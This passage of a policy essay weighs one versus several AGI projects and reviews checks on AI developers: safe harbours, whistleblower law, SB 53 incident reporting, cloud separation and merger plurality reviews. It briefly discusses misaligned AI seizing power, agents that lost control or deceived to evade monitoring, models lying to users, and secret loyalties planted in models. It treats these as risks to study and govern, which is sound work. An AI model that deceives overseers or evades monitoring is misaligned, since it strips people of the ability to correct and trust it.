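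In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar lean against a single project, but some of their online readers made strong arguments for one. One reader compares each attempt to build AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls represent aligned systems and others misaligned ones. If each project has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance that at least one of six independent projects does so is 26%.

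This risk would exist even if nobody raced. But the argument depends on a misaligned system being able to do more harm than aligned ones could prevent. The reader thinks this is likely, since people are easy to kill and threatening a few might be enough to seize power. An aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one might not help much.

The same reader makes a similar argument about theft. Suppose a foreign government has a 50% chance of stealing a model from a single project. If there were three projects and it divided its effort between them, its chance might fall to 33% at each, but its chance of stealing at least one model would be 70%. The single project is therefore safer unless it attracts so many more attacks that its risk rises above 70%.

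A single project could also stop to investigate a warning sign without losing ground to a domestic rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a US national project would make it simpler to halt AI development later, because fewer developers would have to coordinate. If the project decided its strategy was too dangerous, it could switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt. According to the paper, such a project would probably also alarm other countries.

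### The case for several

Davidson and Hadshar worry most about the power a single project would have. They describe three ways it would weaken outside checks:

- **Fewer experts outside.** Rival developers have the skill to recognise malpractice and a reason to expose it. Without them, a secret loyalty would be easier to plant in a model.
- **Less pressure to share.** Competing developers have to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price. A sole developer could keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker one.
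- **Closer ties to government.** A president has limited time to supervise AI projects, so the fewer there are, the more closely each will be tied to the government.

A government could order a sole developer to share its models and publish its risk assessments, but Davidson and Hadshar point out that a government can reverse such an order. A developer with competitors shares its models because it would otherwise lose customers.

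Davidson also answers the urn argument. One careful developer might change how every developer behaves by finding a reliable way to align powerful systems, producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes models seek power, or showing that a safe method can also be profitable. The reader put the chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe at 75% for the alignment method, 30% for the evidence and 20% for the proof of profitability, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

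Another reader cited nuclear fusion as a warning against putting all research under one programme. In this account, researchers tried many reactor designs in the 1960s, but progress slowed after supporters of one very large design won most of the government funding. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty may have led to the centralisation rather than the other way round. Even so, if a sole AI project chose the wrong approach to alignment, it would have no domestic rival trying a different one.

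### What Davidson and Hadshar are unsure about

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", but they call its overall effect very unclear. They are particularly unsure about security. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. It could also have more people able to leak a secret than all the separate projects combined. For example, three companies with 100 staff each have 300 such people, while a national project might hire 1,000. In the discussion, one of them estimates that the US government could give two to five projects strong protection against foreign states, which would remove much of the security argument for having only one.

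The effect on the race with China is equally hard to predict. Combining American computing power in one project could lengthen the US lead and leave more time to pause. But China might respond by centralising too, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop when that was most important.

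Davidson and Hadshar do not think centralisation is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. They expect how well projects are designed to matter more than how many there are. A later comment, apparently Davidson's, says that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

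### One body trains, many companies sell

Davidson and Hadshar suggest a compromise in which one body does only the initial training and safety testing. More than five companies would then adapt the model, sell access to it and test it for particular uses. The training body would not be allowed to sell services or spend money on lobbying. Belfield's partnership could work similarly, by sending its models to licensed organisations in each member country. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that supplies uranium to nuclear power stations.

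This design would end the domestic race in initial training while leaving several skilled companies able to inspect the result. But every company would inherit any fault from the initial training. The companies would also depend on the central body for their next model, so they might hesitate to criticise that body, as some evaluators hesitate to criticise developers they depend on for access.

### Bostrom's open global investment

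In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AGI in private companies but letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and could block a dangerous product, but would promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom describes versions with one company and with several, and takes no position on which is better. If there are several companies, one that refuses to build something harmful may lose the business to another, and Bostrom accepts this as an argument for having one or very few.

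Letting people around the world own shares in a frontier AI project is appealing partly because a US national project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. But owning shares does not guarantee much influence. In one illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a founder's shares carry 1,000. A founder with one million shares would then have a billion votes, enough to outvote the holders of 900 million ordinary shares.

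Shareholders also have mixed incentives to check the company. Bostrom wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they will defend it against seizure. That could help it refuse a government, but the same leaders would lose money if somebody exposed a serious fault. The FTC's findings about cloud companies raise the same concern on a smaller scale.

Bostrom also suggests giving foreign governments a physical way to resist a seizure. Suppose nine countries hold digital keys, and the company's data centres run only while at least four of them keep sending approval. Any six countries could shut the data centres down by withholding approval. The host government would need to keep only four on its side to prevent this, just as Montesinos had to bribe only enough members of Congress for a majority.

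### A multilateral project with an end date

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its proposal on Intelsat, an organisation that several governments set up to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier AI training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work.

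The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing its values, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders to agree, so any four of the other eight founders could block them. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and all the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, so that no country could run a stolen copy by itself.

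The arrangement would last until five years after the arrival of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that the first AGI project might become powerful enough to govern the world in effect, and that people would be better able to design a permanent system later, with AI's help. An end date prevents the founders from claiming permanent authority, but cannot by itself make a very powerful project give up control.

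Forethought published both notes as work in progress. The project proposal tentatively favours an international project over the alternatives, but says such a project could be bureaucratic and could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

The table compares who could act as a check under each design:

| Design | Who could detect | Who could refuse | Who could counter | Who could abolish these checks |
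|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership | Allies, partner companies, Congress | Allies and companies, by withdrawing | Few inside the alliance | The US government, as main decision-maker |
| Central training, competing sellers | Companies adapting the model | The central body; each company for its own customers | Companies, using their versions of the model | The central body or its government, by ending access |
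| Open investment, one company | Staff, the board and regulators | The company, host government and voting shareholders | Countries holding shutdown keys | The host government, or whoever holds most votes |
| Open investment, several companies | The same groups, plus rivals | Each company, though rivals may replace it | Rivals with similar models | The host government, by seizure or forced merger |
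| Multilateral project | Founders and contracted companies | The United States, or any four other founders | Founders with kill switches | The founders together, or the United States by seizing the project |

### One developer need not mean one overseer

How many organisations build frontier AI and how many oversee it are separate choices. Several governments, courts and inspectors could oversee a single project, while one licensing office could oversee six developers. The United States moved towards a single overseer in June 2026, when it began to control the release of several companies' models. One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers argued that regulation this strong amounts to centralisation. Davidson replied that several developers under strict rules are still very different from one project with sole control of the technology.

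*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of international agreements to compare central and divided oversight. A central body can prevent rules from working against each other. From 1987, for example, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, which conflicted with climate agreements because they are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries took decades to resolve the conflict. A single body also saves poorer countries and campaign groups the cost of attending many separate meetings.

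But large agreements take time. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs. A later round with 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. A central overseer may also be easier to capture because lobbyists need to influence only one body, although a rich company can send representatives to ten bodies more easily than a small charity can. Cihon and colleagues warn that a weak central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", since its existence may block attempts to create a better one.

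The alternative is polycentric governance, in which several authorities have overlapping responsibilities. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that this resists capture because anyone trying to manipulate the system must influence more bodies that can say no. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that overlapping authorities can replace one another and try different rules. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) would divide the work among developers, the organisations that use AI, regulators and the public. These are theoretical arguments, not tests of AI oversight, but they fit the evidence from Peru as long as each body can act alone.

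Several bodies can share oversight of a single developer, but some of them must be independent of the government running the project. Foreign governments, independent courts and outside evaluators with a legal right of access would help more than several agencies under the same president.

### The disagreements of fact

Some of the disagreement is about how to compare a misaligned AI with a dictatorship, but much of it is about facts nobody yet knows, such as how hard alignment will be. Suppose the risk of somebody using AI to seize power is 10% with one project, 4% with two and 2% with six, and that each project has the same independent chance of producing a catastrophically misaligned system. The table shows the chance of at least one of these disasters.

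| Projects | 1% misalignment risk per project | 5% per project | 10% per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 13.4% | 22.2% |
| 6 | 7.7% | 28.0% | 47.9% |

With these invented numbers, two projects are safest if alignment is fairly easy, and one is safest if it is hard. Davidson and Hadshar put the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many of their critics do, which helps to explain why they prefer several projects. Six projects would be safer than the table suggests if their systems tended to fail together or if good systems could contain a bad one, and riskier if racing raised each project's risk.

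The two sides also disagree about how far regulation can reduce racing. Davidson and Hadshar think governments could control most of the harm from competition between American companies, and that customers would reward safer models. The reader who proposed the urn argument became less hopeful about customers after people, including that reader, kept using very capable models that sometimes lied to them. The US government has since shown that it can delay a release within days, but a delay does not stop a company from training the next model. American regulation also cannot slow China, so one commenter thought there was a stronger case for merging the American and Chinese projects than for merging the American ones.

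Finally, they disagree about whether internal checks would survive once a project became powerful. Belfield expects allies to have influence because they could withdraw their money, talent and chipmaking equipment. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. As Belfield notes, its leaders hid the funding from Congress and the vice-president, and Britain and Canada were denied access to the bomb after the war despite having contributed research and scientists. Allies would have more leverage if the project kept needing something from them, such as new chips every year, but they could lose it if the project's AI learned to design and manufacture the chips itself.

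## Which policies add checkers without adding developers?

An organisation can check a frontier model for far less than it costs to train one. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's AI safety law starts to apply, would need about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A university group could rent 64 of the same chips for three months of testing for about $280,000. A government could therefore fund computing for 500 such groups for the price of one fairly small frontier training run. It would be harder to find enough skilled people and to ensure that they can access the right systems and publish what they find.

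### Access and legal protection for researchers

Norvane's terms of service might forbid customers from trying to make its agent misbehave. If the university group tries anyway, Norvane could close its account or threaten to sue. A "safe harbour" protects researchers who test a model in good faith from both. It helps detect problems, and developers have to provide little more than free use of the model and staff to screen applicants, though an attacker might pose as a researcher.

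The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a safe harbour for independent evaluators. Developers that sign the code promise to give these evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain safety conditions. But signing is voluntary, Meta declined, and developers choose which evaluators get access.

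California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how far outside evaluators took part before each release. It gives outsiders no right of access, and a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

The evidence for open access is indirect but fairly good. Researchers did not need an invitation from the companies to measure Volkswagen's emissions or to find text that bypassed several chatbots' safety training.

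### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees often see faults first, but speaking up can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares rather than sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Most US whistleblower laws for private companies would have helped little, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are legal.

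SB 53 has protected some AI employees since January 2026. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

| | SB 53 | Federal proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | AI employees in general; the defence bill amendment adds contractors |
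| What they can report | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| Whom they can tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues | Government bodies and people inside the company |
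| Position | In force | Proposed |

SB 53 has some strong protections for employees who make reports. If an employee shows, for example, that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give whoever made a report monthly updates on any investigation.

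The main weakness of SB 53 is how few people it covers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and a California State Assembly analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors. An outside engineer who helps Norvane build its tests would have no protection under SB 53. A Norvane salesperson who heard about the missing alarms wouldn't either, though California's general whistleblower rules would cover them if their report revealed a breach of the law.

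SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, only those to the company or the government. And it excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so an engineer who objected to a lawful but alarming surveillance programme could not rely on the law.

Whistleblower protection mainly strengthens detection, and it costs the public little. There is good reason to expect it to work, since employees exposed more cases of corporate fraud than any other group in Dyck and colleagues' early figures. But there are no results yet for AI. California's attorney general will publish the first anonymised summary of employees' reports in 2027.

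### Incident reports and required evaluations

A duty to report incidents gives other organisations the early warning that Hugging Face lacked. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025), which is a weak deterrent for a company with OpenAI's computing budget.

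OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' behaviour in May and June. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that its agents' conduct did not meet that standard. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, which excludes many of the near-misses that other developers could learn from.

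SB 53 covers models that developers use only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so they add a government checker but do not help researchers or rivals.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the code of practice, developers should normally also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, compared with California's usual 15 days. However, the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it may not apply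 to a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

According to Shelby, the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission's power to fine their developers was due to begin a year later, so there has been little time to see whether enforcement works. A provisional agreement in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which include managing electricity supply, from August 2026 to December 2027.

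The United States has no equivalent federal law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would require independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill. An audit required by law is harder for a developer to abandon than one promised under the White House accord, but Congress would still have to decide who chooses and pays the auditor.

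### Public computers for researchers

A university that cannot afford to run an open-weight model gains little from legal access to it. At the prices used above, renting a public cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $17.5 million a year. The cluster would strengthen detection, and it would also strengthen countering if researchers used it to build defensive tools.

SB 53 includes a plan for such a cluster, called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. A group of academics, union representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts would design it and report by January 2027. But this part of the law takes effect only if the state provides money for it.

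In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) warn that a proposed US research resource could end up buying computing capacity from the largest cloud companies. Researchers would then depend on companies they might need to criticise, and public money would strengthen those companies. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer a publicly owned cloud, or a cooperative one owned by universities, non-profits and government.

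Even a publicly owned cluster would not give researchers access to the internals of a closed model. It would probably help them most in finding flaws that open and closed models share.

### Government testers

A government institute can employ testers without depending on a developer's money, and may get access that universities cannot. In July, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute compared several developers' models and found unauthorised attacks. But a public body can depend too heavily on its own government.

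The US testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The administration can delay a model's release and has punished a developer for refusing its terms. If administration staff also influence what the centre investigates, a developer may find it hard to tell a safety finding from political pressure. A fixed budget, a legal duty to publish results and protection against political dismissal would help more than extra testing staff, which would not solve this problem.

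Congress may give the federal government more power over AI while removing other overseers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would create a legal duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a House proposal from June that would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. A single set of rules would be simpler for developers, but if it overrode SB 53, employees could lose a way to report concerns to a state official who does not answer to the president.

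The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the financial system, which puts the supplier under financial regulators' oversight. Shelby reports that commentators expect major AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. Designating them would help when a bank cannot see or fix a weakness in a model that many other banks also rely on.

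### Separating cloud companies from developers

Competition policy can also create checkers. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft had to separate their cloud businesses from their AI models, there would be three more independent companies but the same number of developers. The new cloud companies would have no models of their own to protect. If the rule also banned investments in developers, they would have no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI either.

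The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue for this kind of separation. Their precedent is a 1906 US law that stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had a financial interest, so that they would not favour their own products over other shippers'. A regulator can enforce such a rule fairly easily, because it only has to check whether a company owns the forbidden business. They prefer rules set in advance to antitrust cases, which may come too late to undo the damage.

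They also propose that cloud companies serve all customers on equal terms. This would protect a developer that criticises its supplier, but it could make it harder for cloud companies to refuse unsafe systems. In the Norvane example, the cloud company refused to host the agent until Norvane retrained it, which a strict equal-access rule might have forbidden. The rule would need an exception for documented safety problems, with a quick appeal so that suppliers could not use the exception to punish critics.

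In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) reply with the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's argument that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but can still profit from a breakthrough. Goldstein and Salib think AI may already be near this level of competition, with about four leading developers and cheaper rivals some months behind. They argue that regulating developers' prices and quality as if they were public utilities would be a disaster, because nobody can predict which research will succeed.

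That is a good argument against setting the price of a chatbot, but it does not settle whether cloud companies should own developers. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave cloud computing and chips out of their analysis, and accept that these markets look more concentrated than the market for models. The level of competition that produces the most innovation may also differ from the level that produces the best checks.

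Separation would force developers to find billions of dollars elsewhere, and some might fail. Goldstein and Salib point out that a ban on combining chips and models might also have prevented Google's move into chips, which gave Nvidia a serious competitor. Limits on exclusive contracts and on investors' access to a developer's plans would be less disruptive and would address several of the terms the FTC found in its partnership study.

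These ideas remain proposals. The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* recommends blocking harmful mergers and partnerships and breaking up dominant companies where necessary. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* proposes limiting supplier deals and, as a last resort, nationalising computing. Regulators have been more cautious. By March 2025, the UK's competition authority had examined OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, and concluded that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules.

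### When a merger removes a checker

Suppose Norvane offers to buy the company whose monitoring system restores the missing alarms. The two products do different jobs, so an ordinary merger review might find no effect on prices. But the monitoring system is the only outside check on the agent for half of Norvane's 300 customers, who would have none after the merger.

Media regulators already know this problem. Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that a newspaper and a television channel may barely compete for customers, yet their merger can still leave the public with fewer independent sources of news. It supports two parallel reviews of media mergers, one of the effect on consumers and one of the effect on plurality. When 21st Century Fox tried to buy the rest of the broadcaster Sky in 2017, British regulators objected because of the effect on news, although the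 deal posed no threat to consumers as buyers.

Prat would measure each news source by its average share of people's attention. A similar measure for AI could give each checker an equal share of each customer's independent checks, then average those shares across customers. If the other 150 electricity companies each use the same three other checkers, the monitoring company's share is 50% and each of the others has about 17%. A simple count would give all four 25% and hide how much depends on one of them. The US communications regulator made this mistake in 2003 with an index that gave *The New York Times* the same weight as a small local paper, and a court rejected the index.

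A plurality review could be useful in AI, for example if Nvidia, which has already invested in Hugging Face, tried to buy the whole company. A competition authority might treat this as a chip designer acquiring a hosting service. In a plurality review, it would also consider what would happen to the security team that detected the July attack. The authority could require Nvidia to sell that part of the business or guarantee its independence.

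Such a review would need a new law in most countries and would depend partly on judgement. To stop companies from inventing checkers to block a rival's deal, reviewers could count only organisations that have already found faults or clearly have the access and skill to find them.

### Do safety rules keep small developers out?

Any rule with a fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be half the revenue of a company that earns $20 million, 2% for one that earns $500 million, and 0.05% for one that earns $20 billion. Even Narechania and Sitaraman, who want more regulation, accept that regulation can create barriers to entry.

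The main laws try to avoid this with size thresholds.

| Law | Where the special duties begin | Extra duties for larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the law presumes to pose systemic risk | No separate revenue threshold for these duties |
| SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million in annual revenue, publish a safety framework and report on risks from internal use |
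| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The most advanced models | Requirements rise with the developer's size |

There is little data on what these rules cost. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and large developers were already writing many of the required documents voluntarily. But on the assumptions at the start of this section, anyone who trains a model large enough for SB 53 spends about $140 million on computing alone. Adding $10 million to that for compliance would rarely decide whether a company could compete at the frontier.

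The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a fixed cost could matter more there. On the same assumptions, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, not much more than a year of compliance at $10 million. Governments could reduce the burden by paying for small developers' evaluations or letting them reuse an existing evaluation of the model they built on.

SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers above a revenue threshold, so a startup with $5 billion from investors and almost no sales could train a frontier model without having to publish one. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. It would not count the revenue of a cloud company that held a minority stake without control. A threshold based on computing spending would cover the startup and still exempt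 a small business that adapts somebody else's model.
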